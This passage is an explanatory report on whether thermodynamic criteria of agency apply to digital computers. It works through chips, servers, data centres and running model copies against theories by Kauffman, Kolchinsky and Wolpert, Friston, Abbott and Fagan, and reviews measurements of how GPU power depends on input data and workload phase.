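# Applying thermodynamic criteria of agency to digital computers

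## What thermodynamic criteria of agency test, and why computers are a hard case

A thermodynamic criterion of agency classifies a system as an agent based on how it handles the energy, entropy or information it needs to persist. The theorists who proposed such criteria mostly started from living cells. They wanted to explain in physical terms, without assuming a mind, how a bacterium swimming towards sugar differs from a stone rolling downhill. Some worded their criteria to apply to any physical system, so a computer is a fair test case.

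Computers are also a difficult case. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can draw similar power whether it is running a chess player, a language model that answers customers' complaints, or a multiplication of two huge tables of random numbers whose product nobody will ever read. Chung, Wu and colleagues found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) that power depends mostly on how much of the circuitry is busy. It also depends on the numbers being processed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a measurement in which the same multiplication drew 67 per cent more power with random values than with constant ones, but this effect concerns patterns of bits and has no evident connection with chess. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, from which an observer could estimate how hard the chip was working but learn very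 little about what the program computed or pursued.

So anyone who ties agency to the handling of energy has to say which energy, and in which system.

### Heat, entropy and the two levels

Heat is energy that passes from a hotter body to a colder one, as when a cup of tea warms the kitchen. Work is energy that moves something in an orderly way. In *The Adjacent Possible*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) uses the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as the constrained release of energy. Kauffman's example is the piston of an old steam engine. Steam molecules fly about at random inside the cylinder, which is the constraint because it lets them push only along the piston's path.

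Shannon entropy measures uncertainty. If a coin lands heads with probability p₁ and tails with probability p₂, its Shannon entropy is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. Physicists often use natural logarithms instead and measure entropy in nats. One bit equals ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats.

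When we say a coin landed heads, we group together the vast number of arrangements of its atoms in which that face is up. Coarse-graining means grouping detailed states in this way and then tracking only the groups.

Entropy production is the total entropy that a process creates in a system and its surroundings together. Suppose the tea, at 350 kelvins (77 °C), gives 1,000 joules of heat to a kitchen at 293 kelvins (20 °C), too little to change either temperature much. The tea loses 1,000/350, or 2.86 joules per kelvin, of entropy. The kitchen gains 1,000/293, or 3.41. The difference, about 0.55 joules per kelvin, is new, and nobody can get rid of it by waiting for the heat to flow back. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, write the same bookkeeping for any system in contact with heat reservoirs:

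σ = ΔS + Σᵢ Qᵢ / (k_B Tᵢ)

Here σ is the entropy production in nats, ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, Qᵢ is the heat that flows out to reservoir i at temperature Tᵢ, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts between nats and joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, σ cannot be negative, and it is zero only for a reversible process.

The Landauer bound follows from the requirement that σ be at least zero. When a caretaker turns a light switch off without knowing whether it was on, the switch's entropy falls from one bit to zero, so ΔS is −ln 2. The surroundings must therefore receive at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins. The same minimum applies to erasing one bit of computer memory. Friction in a real switch produces far more heat than this, and according to Wolpert and colleagues, ordinary computers also exceed the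 minimum by several orders of magnitude.

A computer can be described physically, by its voltages, currents, temperatures and heat, or computationally, by the states and steps of its program. Two pocket calculators, one powered by a fresh battery and the other by a solar cell, differ physically but both show 12 after someone enters 7 + 5. Coarse-graining connects the two levels. A memory cell holds a 1 whenever its charge lies within a certain range, so one computational state corresponds to very many physical states. Somebody has to choose which variables count. Wolpert and colleagues call these variables "information-bearing degrees of freedom" and report that researchers have no agreed definition of which computation an arbitrary physical system performs. Hardly anyone would dispute the choice for a calculator, but the missing definition is more worrying for a theory that is supposed to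 find agents in nature without a manual.

### Three families of criteria

Giving off heat is too weak a criterion for agency, since a candle flame does it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) strengthens this objection, arguing that a structure that only dissipates energy uses up the conditions that sustain it as fast as possible. Each of the three families of criteria below requires something more than dissipation.

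Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, asked what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. His starting example was a bacterium in a sugar gradient, which everybody describes as going to get food although it is "just" a physical system. He concluded that such a system must make copies of itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle is a series of steps that returns an engine to its starting condition. During the cycle, a process that runs by itself drives another that would not, as the expansion of hot gas in a piston engine drives the recompression. Kauffman's deeper interest is in the constraints that channel energy into work. Steam needs a constraint such as a cylinder to do work, and making the cylinder also takes work. A cell spends energy on building membranes and enzymes, which channel further releases of energy, and the process repeats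 until the cell has built a second cell. Later authors developed this loop into "closure of constraints", in which each constraint depends on others that the same system maintains. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the step "from a flame to a cell".

Kauffman also designed a molecule-sized example, simple enough to check against the definition. A strand of DNA six letters long reproduces by joining two three-letter fragments into a copy of itself. The breakdown of pyrophosphate, an energy-rich molecule, pushes the copying further than it would go at equilibrium. Light then supplies the energy to rebuild the pyrophosphate, and chemical feedback makes the two halves of the cycle take turns. Chemists had already made the self-copying strand, but the coupled system existed only as equations. In simulations for NASA with thirteen adjustable rates, which Kauffman describes in *Autonomous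 Agents*, the strand coupled to the pyrophosphate cycle reproduced more than the strand without it. The system stops working at equilibrium, and Kauffman holds that the same is true of agency in general. He says that definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false, and in a short piece for Edge, an online science magazine, he admitted that he was not sure of his answer.

The second family of criteria concerns information that a system uses to stay in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, observe that most correlations between a system and its surroundings make no difference to whether the system survives. Their test is to scramble the correlations and see whether survival is affected. If hurricanes were moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, an hour later they would be in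 about the same condition as before. If birds that had hidden food for the winter were moved to unfamiliar forests, more of them would die, because their memories would no longer match where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the term "semantic information" only for the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain itself, and they measure maintenance with a viability function, which gives the degree to which the system still exists. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reviews later work in which researchers added noise to the senses of a simulated forager to find how much of its information it needed to survive.

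The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask "if things exist, what must they do?" rather than what things must do in order to exist. A thing in their sense has a boundary, called a Markov blanket. Once an observer knows the state of this boundary, the inside carries no further information about the outside. A thing also keeps to a limited set of characteristic states, as a human body keeps to about 37 °C. They argue that the inside of such a thing can be read as encoding a probability distribution over what lies outside, and that the whole can be described as minimising variational free energy, a statistical quantity that is an upper bound on how improbable the thing's current state is, measured as −ln p. A persisting system therefore behaves as if it were inferring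 the causes of its sensations and acting to keep them unsurprising. The principle is more a way of describing whatever already persists than a test, and Friston and colleagues concede that as a mathematical statement it cannot be falsified. However, Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, stresses that some systems fail its conditions.

Variational free energy is different from the free energy of physics, and confusing the two would affect the rest of this report. In nineteenth-century physics, free energy is the energy in a system that is available for work, such as pushing a piston. Variational free energy, as Kenny (2025) explains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, is an abstract quantity with the same mathematical form, which machine-learning researchers adopted for approximate inference. Friston and colleagues themselves say the two are not the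 same kind of thing.

### A bacterium and a program

A bacterium satisfies all of these criteria. *Escherichia coli* takes in fuel, turns its flagella (the rotating filaments that propel it), repairs itself and divides, so it meets Kauffman's criterion. It uses information about chemical gradients to find food, which is the sort of information Kolchinsky and Wolpert had in mind; they note that a mutant that swam away from food would have information of negative value. Friston and colleagues use a single cell to illustrate a Markov blanket, with the membrane on the sensing side.

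*E. coli* passes all three tests through one mechanism, which is more telling than the separate passes. *Bacterial aerotaxis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the bacterium steers by its own energy supply. A receptor protein called Aer tracks the flow of electrons in the cell's respiration through the chemical state of a small molecule attached to it. When oxidised, this molecule raises the activity of an enzyme, CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a messenger protein. The messenger makes the flagellar motor reverse, and the cell tumbles into a new direction. When reduced, the molecule damps CheA, and the cell keeps swimming straight. A second receptor, Tsr, responds to the voltage and acidity difference across the membrane, which also drives the flagellar motor. Sensing itself uses energy. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* reports that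 responding to a sudden change in a chemical signal takes *E. coli* about a tenth of the energy it uses over the same period to keep its sensing apparatus running.

A physicist studying a cell therefore rarely needs to decide whether a criterion concerns energy, information or survival, because a measurement of one is also evidence about the others.

In a computer program, the three are separate. A chess program runs on power from a socket, supplied at a rate that does not depend on how well it plays. Bacteria also rely on outside supplies, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) emphasizes that organisms depend on flows of matter and energy they do not produce alone. But a bacterium that stops finding sugar loses the machinery it uses to look for sugar, whereas a chess program that loses every game keeps running until somebody closes it. A robot that had to find its own charging point would fall somewhere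 in between, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that the concept of an autonomous agent could in principle extend to robots.

Computers also differ in how their memory is maintained. A GPU's main memory stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so a circuit repeatedly reads and rewrites every cell. The circuit spends energy to keep the program's states from decaying, which is what a thermodynamic criterion tests for. But the program plays no part in this work, and the circuit refreshes a chess engine the same way it refreshes a block of leftover random numbers.

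A technician can also copy the same model onto a thousand machines, or halt it on one chip and resume it on another. Each machine uses its own electricity and gives off its own heat, but the program, as a pattern of computational states, is the same in all of them. If one machine burns out, it is not obvious that anything in the program's existence has ended. A bacterium has no other body in which it could continue. Copying a file is also not reproduction in Kauffman's sense, or not straightforwardly, because a dividing cell builds the apparatus that will run the copy, whereas even a computer virus that spreads without human help relies on chips that others made.

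Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, treats such differences as decisive. Engineers design computers to keep software as separate as possible from hardware. A cell has no such separation, since its genome specifies the enzymes that read and copy the genome. An organism makes itself and so has a goal of its own, to go on living, whereas an algorithm receives its objective and its computing environment from outside. Jaeger concludes that algorithms are not agents and will not become agents. The contrast is hard to fault, but the conclusion needs a further premise, that only material self-manufacture counts. Jaeger grants that programs can emulate self-producing organisation, and that cellular automata, which are grids of cells updated by simple rules, have long done so. Someone who thinks the organisation is what matters could ask why it should not count when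 it occurs among the states of a program.

The criteria could be applied at either the physical or the computational level. At the physical level, a computer is a hot chip with an external power supply, and the chess player and the meaningless matrix product look much alike. The details that separate them appear at the computational level, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert remark that much of their approach would work for any dynamical system, physical or not. Must the criteria therefore be restated over computational states before we can use them to assess a program?

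If a criterion applies equally to systems with no temperature and no heat, its connection with physics is optional. Wiese notes that, under the free energy principle, a system's physical dynamics determine the computation they carry out, but not the reverse. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show something similar for energy. Without suitable assumptions about the accounting boundary, which determines which energy flows and which memory are attributed to the system, the information a system gains need not be tightly linked to the heat released inside it. This leaves open whether a criterion that refers only to a program's states is still thermodynamic.

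## Choosing the system and applying the criteria to the machine itself

To apply the criteria at the physical level, an investigator must first choose which system to test. The smallest obvious candidate is the chip. The next is the server, a computer that houses several chips along with fans and a power converter, and the third is the data centre, together with its staff and power supply. The fourth is one running copy of a model, meaning one set of its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) loaded into memory and answering requests. Anyone can put an electricity meter on the first three. The running copy is what most people have in mind when they ask whether an AI is an agent, but it is much harder to locate.

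### Looking for the model in the hardware

Large models do not fit on one chip. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling the work of AI agents, describes a cluster whose GPUs each hold 80 gigabytes, so each copy of the model runs on four GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer, does the multiplications for its slice, and swaps partial results with the other three before the next layer begins. A server has eight GPUs and could hold two copies of the model, and the whole cluster of 64 GPUs could hold sixteen.

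Small models leave spare capacity on a GPU. *Portable acceleration of CMS computing workflows with coprocessors as a service* (2024) reports that, in tests for the CMS experiment at the CERN particle-physics laboratory, one GPU could serve about 64 client jobs with a model called DeepTau, or about 520 with another called DeepMET. A single GPU could also host several models together, and giving each model its own GPU improved performance by only 3 to 5 per cent.

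GPUs gain much of their speed by processing requests in batches. The chip fetches a weight from memory once and multiplies it by numbers from every request in the batch. *Model-driven Cluster Resource Management for AI Workloads in Edge Clouds* (2022) models a batch as one logical request with a faster service rate, and the predicted response times closely matched measured ones for batches of up to 32. Because the same circuits may be working on different people's requests at once, a temperature reading would not show how much of the heat came from each request.

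In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), the philosopher Derek Shiller considers what this interweaving means for consciousness. A GPU cluster could contain many interwoven minds, or at most one, and Shiller finds both options coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. Agency raises the same counting problem, since we can't tell from the voltages and temperatures whether a batch of 32 conversations contains one candidate or 32. Shiller's *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* introduces "enbrainment", the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out an algorithm's major parts. Brains score fairly high because different regions do different jobs. A GPU presumably scores low because the same arithmetic circuits work through one layer of the model after another.

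A running copy can also move between chips. The programming tasks in *SAGA* took 37 steps on average and as many as 150, and each step was a new request to the model. A scheduler can send step 12 to one group of chips and step 13 to another, as long as it sends the text so far as well. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) runs into this difficulty when it considers counting AI individuals, because people can transmit, clone or fork them. Tying each individual to a piece of hardware does not help much, because the same hardware may run separate models.

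### The four verdicts

Kauffman's criterion requires a system to copy itself and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. A chip seems to meet the second requirement. At each tick of its clock, current flowing from high voltage to low charges tiny capacitors, which would not charge by themselves, and the capacitors later discharge and return to their initial state. But factories make chips and servers, so neither copies itself. A data centre's staff replace worn parts, so the data centre gradually rebuilds itself, but outside contractors build the next one. An investigator who wants full reproduction has to widen the system to include the construction firms, chip factories and power stations, which together make up a good part of an industrial economy.

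Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. A rock is one of their examples of a system with very little. Moving rocks between fields would hardly change how many crumble to dust within a year. Similarly, a chip moved to another socket with the same voltage and equally cool air lasts about as long. Modern chips differ slightly from rocks because they contain temperature sensors and slow down when they get hot, and some would fail if their readings no longer matched their actual temperature. A server also has fans that speed up in a warm room, but all of this is self-maintenance on the level of a thermostat.

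The data centre with its staff passes easily. The staff know when a storm is coming, which supplier has spare parts and how much diesel is left for the generators. If they were suddenly put in charge of a data centre in another country with only their old knowledge, equipment would start to fail and they would ring the wrong suppliers. Over a single hour the change would hardly matter, though, so whether the system passes depends on the timescale. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist ordinarily chooses the timescale and the line between system and environment.

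The running copy physically consists of charges spread over the memory of four chips. Those charges stay in place whether the model's picture of the world is right or wrong. Over a year the case is less clear, because a model whose answers no longer fitted the world would lose its users and the company would retire it. Textbooks persist in a similar way, since publishers reprint the accurate ones. Few people would call a textbook an agent, so persistence through other people's decisions should probably not count for much.

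| Candidate | Copies itself and does work cycles? | Uses information to persist? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Work cycles only | Barely | Slows down when hot, but a factory made it and others supply it |
| Server | Work cycles only | A little | Adjusts its fans, but cannot replace a broken one |
| Data centre with staff and power supply | Partly | Yes | People inside the boundary repair it, supply it and plan ahead |
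| One running copy of a model | No | Not over a day; over a year, only through its operators | The computer keeps its memory intact whatever it computes |

The free energy principle adds little here, since chips, servers and buildings all persist.

The verdict that the data centre does well on the criteria is correct as far as it goes, but it has nothing to do with AI. A cold store with technicians, a backup generator and a maintenance contract would do equally well for the same reasons, and so would the data centre if all its chips spent the year multiplying random numbers.

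Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the system less arbitrarily by trying different divisions of the world into system and environment and keeping those that maximise a measure of semantic information. They leave this to future work. Such a search might not identify the data centre as a whole as the system. Each technician already has a great deal of information that he or she needs to stay alive, so the search might well identify the technicians instead, with the building as part of their environment.

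### What the energy balance leaves open

Takahashi and Hayashi wanted to compare the energy efficiency of AI systems, which forced them to be explicit about what lies inside the accounting boundary. For one episode of operation they write:

E_cons = Q_diss + ΔU_sys + W_out + ΔE_store

E_cons is the energy the system consumes, measured for the chosen boundary, and Q_diss is the heat it releases. ΔU_sys is the change in internal energy inside the boundary, W_out is useful work delivered outside it, and ΔE_store is energy the system stores and can recover later, for instance in a battery. For a chip in steady use, the last three terms are close to zero, so a chip that takes in 400 joules a second gives off about 400 joules a second as heat.

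None of the four terms stands for self-maintenance. When a cell rebuilds its membrane, most of the energy it spends ends up in Q_diss and a little may go into ΔU_sys, so the totals alone would not distinguish repair from waste. The investigator has to look at what the energy did inside the boundary, and that depends on where the boundary is drawn. If a technician replaces a server's broken fan, the same repair counts as outside help when the boundary is around the server, and as self-repair when it is around the data centre and its staff.

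During a power cut, the terms in the energy equation depend on whether the system is a data centre or a server inside it. Suppose the grid fails for ten minutes and batteries supply a data centre that uses one megawatt. No energy enters the building, so E_cons is zero. The building still gives off 600 megajoules of heat, so ΔE_store is minus 600 megajoules. The data centre runs on stored energy, as a hibernating bear does. A server inside it takes in electricity and gives off heat as usual, so the power cut doesn't change the energy balance at the server's boundary.

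For the running copy there is no natural place to put the meter. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend that anyone measuring a system on shared infrastructure report the total energy at the wall, adjusted for cooling and other overheads, and state a rule for dividing up the power that the machines draw when idle. The rule matters a lot. Suppose four GPUs draw 400 watts when idle and 1,600 watts when they serve 32 conversations:

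- If each conversation gets an equal share of the total, its share is 50 watts.
- If only the power above idle counts, its share is 37.5 watts.
- If 31 users log off and the draw falls to 1,000 watts, the remaining conversation's share of the total jumps to 1,000 watts, although its own computation has not changed.
- If cooling and other overheads add a fifth, that last figure becomes 1,200 watts.

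Time raises a similar problem. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training a one-billion-weight model called Pythia took about 7.3 billion joules, or some 2,000 kilowatt-hours, counting only the computation on the GPUs. Other machines used that energy to set the model's weights long before the running copy started, whereas a bacterium's growth takes place within its own body.

The energy accounting should also include memory. An operating system gives a program blank memory, and blanking it takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi insist on counting this energy when comparing a system with the Landauer bound. By that accounting, the running copy depends on others for the order in its blank memory as well as for electricity.

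The energy balance of a refrigerator also depends on whether the system includes the kitchen, and physicists deal with this by stating the boundary. That is enough for calculating a number, but less satisfactory for identifying the agent, because the investigator has already supplied part of the answer by choosing the boundary. The problem is milder with a bacterium. One membrane encloses the fuel, the memory and the repair machinery, so almost any sensible boundary gives the same result.

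### Abbott's argument that software runs for free

In one respect, the running copy looks more like a living thing than the chip does. When the power is cut, the copy in memory is lost almost at once, while the chip is still intact a year later. Why, then, does the copy meet the thermodynamic criteria so poorly?

In *Emergence Explained*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott (2006) defines most entities as regions that keep their entropy low and perpetuate themselves. Some, such as atoms, need no supply of energy, because it takes energy to pull them apart. Others need a steady flow. A hurricane draws in warm, moist air, the moisture condenses higher up and releases heat, and the heat maintains the pressure difference that draws in more air. Abbott calls an entity autonomous if it shapes how outside energy acts on it, a broad definition that most powered machines satisfy. He still distinguishes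 machines from hurricanes, because a hurricane uses some of its energy to maintain itself, while a machine is usually a stable frame that energy flows through.

Abbott applies this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. On this view, the ship alone is an ordinary stable object, but the ship and its maintenance crew together form an autonomous entity that perpetuates itself with energy from the surrounding society. A data centre and its staff also fit this description, so Abbott's reasoning supports the verdict in the table.

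Software is different again because the computer holds its parts together, so computer scientists can specify a program and assume that it will run. As Abbott puts it, "Software does not have to pay its energy bill; the rest of nature does." In a simulation of a rabbit that eats grass, for example, the programmer can subtract energy points whenever the rabbit moves and delete it when the points run out. But the computer stores a starving rabbit's coordinates as reliably as a well-fed one's. The rabbit dies because of a rule about points, and its physical record would have lasted without the grass.

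Abbott looks for a better counterpart to energy inside software and tries the thread, a sequence of instructions that the computer allots processing time. He admits that the analogy fails because many programs can freely start new threads, as if an animal could create unlimited energy for itself. He concludes that the field needs a theory of thermodynamic computing.

The central point seems right, since a GPU refreshes a program's memory without the program's help, but some of the supporting claims are weaker. Abbott writes that no artificial entity procures its own energy, but a robot vacuum cleaner does so in a modest way when it runs low on battery and drives to its charging dock. He also writes that the energy software uses is not visible to it, but a laptop's operating system reads the battery level and dims the screen.

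Abbott notes that many social and economic entities take in energy in "frozen" form, such as food or money. An AI agent that sold its services and used the income to rent its servers would pay for its energy much as a company does, and it would lose the servers if its work got worse. The hosting company's employees would still do the repairs, but people also rely on others to repair their buildings and grow their food. Abbott's argument is therefore weaker against software in general than against software as people usually deploy it, where it remains strong.

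### Does organised dissipation single out the model?

In a more ambitious theory that tries to get from dissipation to goals, Fagan (2026, *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*) conjectures that dissipation becomes organised through goal-directed work. A fluid heated strongly from below forms regular circulating cells, which carry heat faster than conduction does. Fagan holds that intelligence arises in the same way. Where obstacles prevent brute-force dissipation, systems that can predict and control their surroundings open up routes that simpler systems cannot reach, and so "organise and accelerate" dissipation.

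By itself, this claim applies to the data centre, which turns a large flow of electricity into heat through extremely intricate structures. It gives no reason to single out the model, because the data centre would do the same if its chips were multiplying random numbers.

Fagan's formulas are more discriminating, because they count effects outside the system. The useful work that an agent causes is

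W_causal = W_port − (ΔA_actual − ΔA_default)

W_port is the energy that the agent sends across its boundary. A is the energy in the surroundings that is still available to do work, and the default is what would have happened had the agent been passive. Suppose a model sends a short command that opens the gate of a dam. The command carries almost no energy. Over the next hour the water loses 1,000 megajoules of available energy, whereas it would have lost only 50 through leaks had the gate stayed shut. W_causal is then 0 − (−1,000 + 50), or 950 megajoules. A random multiplication whose product nobody reads would have no such effect, so the formula separates the two programs by their consequences.

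Oddly, it also makes W_causal negative when a program switches off the lights in empty offices, because less energy dissipates than would have by default. Fagan can avoid this with a further operation that picks out the part of the effect relevant to a goal, but the goal is, in Fagan's words, "externally specified". Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to approaches of this kind in general, because information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal rather than for the system. The objection is serious for a theory of agency, since much of what people want to know about an AI system is whether it has goals of its own.

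It is also unclear which boundary to use when attributing the dam's 950 megajoules. The command passes from the running copy through the server and out of the data centre, so all three cause the same 950 megajoules. Fagan defines intelligence as W_causal divided by the amount of information the system irreversibly processes, and identifies the agent with the choice of boundary and internal states that maximises this ratio and a companion ratio for preserved information. That rules out the data centre if a smaller system does the same job with less processing. Fagan also requires that the system's parts not evolve independently of one another. Two conversations in a batch might therefore count as separate systems if the description tracks only their computational states, but as one system if it tracks the chip's temperature.

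The boundary can keep shrinking, which is a problem. The last switch in the chain, which sends the signal to the gate, causes the same 950 megajoules while processing perhaps a single bit. It has two stable states, and everything that influences it comes in through its input. The switch scores better on the ratios than the model, the server or the data centre. Fagan requires the boundary to preserve whatever the system needs for prediction and control, presumably to exclude such cases, but the switch still controls the gate if the model counts as part of its environment.

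The amount of irreversible processing is uncertain because Fagan calculates it in two ways. The first uses physical dissipation, so a chip giving off 400 watts at 300 kelvins would process about 10²³ nats a second, nearly all of it waste that has little to do with any particular program. The second uses the system's coarse-grained states and compares the probabilities of their histories run forwards and backwards, which can give a far lower figure. The second method also suits a running copy better, because moving a memory from one place to another within the agent then adds nothing to the total.

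Fagan argues that intelligent systems tend to preserve themselves, because rebuilding a lost distinction requires at least ln 2 nats of irreversible processing and so lowers the ratio. For a model on a server, the resulting pressure towards self-preservation is tiny. At the Landauer bound, rewriting all 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B would take about three billionths of a joule. A low score also does not make a system change its behaviour unless something selects for high scores, and Fagan presents that selection as conjecture. The theory can single out a running copy only after someone has decided which states belong to the program and which of its effects count as its goal.

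## Measuring whether a GPU's heat follows what it computes

The case against applying the criteria to hardware depends on the assumption that a GPU gives off about the same heat whether it plays chess or multiplies random numbers. If that assumption is wrong, someone with a precise enough meter could perhaps tell the two apart without looking at the program, and the physical level would be more useful to a theory of agency. Engineers have measured how a chip's power depends on its work, mostly because electricity and cooling cost money. They record electrical power in watts, which for a chip is also a good measure of its heat.

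### One multiplication at 239 and 398 watts

The 67 per cent difference between random and constant values comes from an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022). An A100, a data-centre GPU rated at 400 watts, multiplied two square tables of numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns, 100 times in a row. Each entry was a 64-bit double-precision number. In one version, every entry of the first table was 2.0 and every entry of the second was 0.5. In the other, the entries were random numbers between 0 and 1.

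Both versions need the same number of multiplications and additions, about 8.8 trillion per product. The chip drew about 239 watts on average with constant entries and about 398 watts with random entries. The random version also ran about 4 per cent slower, so it used about 74 per cent more energy in total. Bhalachandra and colleagues repeated their experiments on three machines, and the results differed by less than 2 per cent.

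The likely cause is bits flipping. A chip draws some power whenever it is on, and more when its transistors switch and the wires between them charge or discharge. If a circuit holding the bits 0101 receives 0101 again, nothing switches, but if it receives 1010, all four bits flip. An A100 has 3,456 circuits for double-precision arithmetic, and each takes in 192 bits at a time, made up of two numbers to multiply and a third to add to the product. When such a circuit multiplies 2.0 by 0.5 over and over, only the running total changes. With random entries, many of the input bits change at every step. The extra 159 watts come to roughly 8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, which is far above the Landauer bound.

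To test this explanation, Bhalachandra and colleagues rearranged the entries. Tables made up half of zeros and half of random numbers drew less power when the zeros sat together in large blocks. When zeros and random numbers alternated as finely as possible, the chip drew as much power as it did with entirely random tables. Even a checkerboard of zeros and one repeated number brought the chip close to its rated power. One sentence can describe that checkerboard, whereas a random table of the same size contains 268 million unrelated numbers. So power follows how much the values change from one step to the next. Because a table with almost no information can produce nearly as much heat as a table full of information, it is hard to infer information from heat.

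The effect is smaller on other hardware. On an ordinary 64-core processor, random entries raised the power by 19 per cent, from about 158 to 188 watts.

In 2024 Gregersen, Patel and Choukse reported a broader set of tests in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, using smaller tables and number formats more common in AI. On an A100, power varied by up to 38 per cent with the input, while the time per multiplication stayed the same to within microseconds. Power fell when they sorted the entries by size, drew them from a small set of values, or replaced more of them with zeros. But putting zeros into an already sorted table could raise the power, with a peak at 30 to 40 per cent zeros. The trends also held on the V100 and the H100, the NVIDIA generations before and after the A100. Power tended to be lower when the two numbers in a multiplication had more bits in common, though there were exceptions.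 Gregersen and colleagues suggest that bit flips cause the variation, but they have yet to test this hypothesis.

The evidence for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips is less direct. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports an accidental discovery of the effect on a B300. One of two methods for moving data between chips seemed faster, but the two test programs had loaded different weights. In a follow-up run that changed only the weights, setting them all to zero cut the time for one kind of matrix product by 39 per cent. The tests did not record power. A possible explanation is that a chip at its power limit slows its clock, so a computation with more bit flips takes longer instead of drawing more watts. In a separate stress test, B300s at their power limit did slow down, from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, but that test varied the size of the matrices and not the values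 in them.

Power readings from NVIDIA's standard reporting tool can be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the same program four times on an A100, for 325 milliseconds each time, and the tool gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. Bhalachandra and colleagues also used that tool, but they averaged over about a minute of steady work, so an error of that size is unlikely to explain their result.

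### What a power meter shows about an AI workload

The phase of a GPU's work is the easiest thing to identify from its power draw. A language model answers a question in two phases. During "prefill" it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. During "decode" it writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) recorded both phases on an MI300X, an AMD GPU rated at 750 watts. Prefill ran close to the rated power and decode ran below it. Over intervals of 50 milliseconds the power looked steady, but readings taken every millisecond showed frequent jumps above the rated limit, especially during prefill.

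Batch size and prompt length also affect the energy used per token. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured more than fifteen language models on H100s. Raising the batch from 32 requests to 256 took most of the chips from less than half busy to almost fully busy, and reduced the energy per token of a model with 70 billion weights by about a quarter. Power stayed roughly constant in larger batches. Lengthening prompts from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token for the largest dense model in that comparison.

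Power readings also show whether a chip is working or idle. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) uses readings from B200 and B300 chips to distinguish a chip that is slower in a comparison despite working hard from one that keeps falling idle between tasks.

Someone with a meter on a GPU that served a single user could therefore estimate how long the question and the answer were. Some researchers make a stronger claim, that each phase has a stable power signature across different families of models. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (Shenoy, Ajeyemi and colleagues, 2026) relies on this claim to model how AI loads disturb an electricity grid, and treats the power of each phase as a constant. In training, the phases include a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. For inference (running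 a trained model), the paper cites two experimental studies as support, TokenPowerBench and *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic, 2025).

Neither study quite supports the claim. Niu and colleagues covered several model families but mostly reported energy per token, which varied a good deal and was 7.3 times higher for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 than for the one-billion-weight version. The constant power they found in large batches is to be expected when chips are fully busy, so we can learn little about the models from it.

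Maliakel and colleagues found that a chip's clock speed barely affected how long decode took, but Shenoy and colleagues cite them for the claim that it doesn't affect decode's power. When Maliakel and colleagues lowered the clock of a Blackwell workstation GPU from 2,842 to 180 megahertz, their five models took only 1 to 6 per cent longer to respond but used 42 per cent less energy on average, so the average power must have fallen by more than 40 per cent. A grid engineer who assumes a fixed clock speed can probably still treat the power of each phase as constant. But an investigator who hoped to recognise a program by its wattage would first have to know the clock speed.

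On a shared machine, the investigator would also have to work out how much of the heat each program produced. León-Vega, Tosato and Cozzini (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Process Energy Consumption on Multi-Socket Systems with GPUs*, point out that hardware sensors cannot do this. They instead count the kinds of instructions each program runs, such as arithmetic, memory access and branching, and estimate its share of the power from the mix. For GPUs, the central error was 9.7 per cent. The method works because different kinds of instructions use different amounts of energy. It would give the same estimate for a program that plays chess to win and one that plays to lose if both ran the same mix of instructions for the same time.

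### Heat from work that nobody uses

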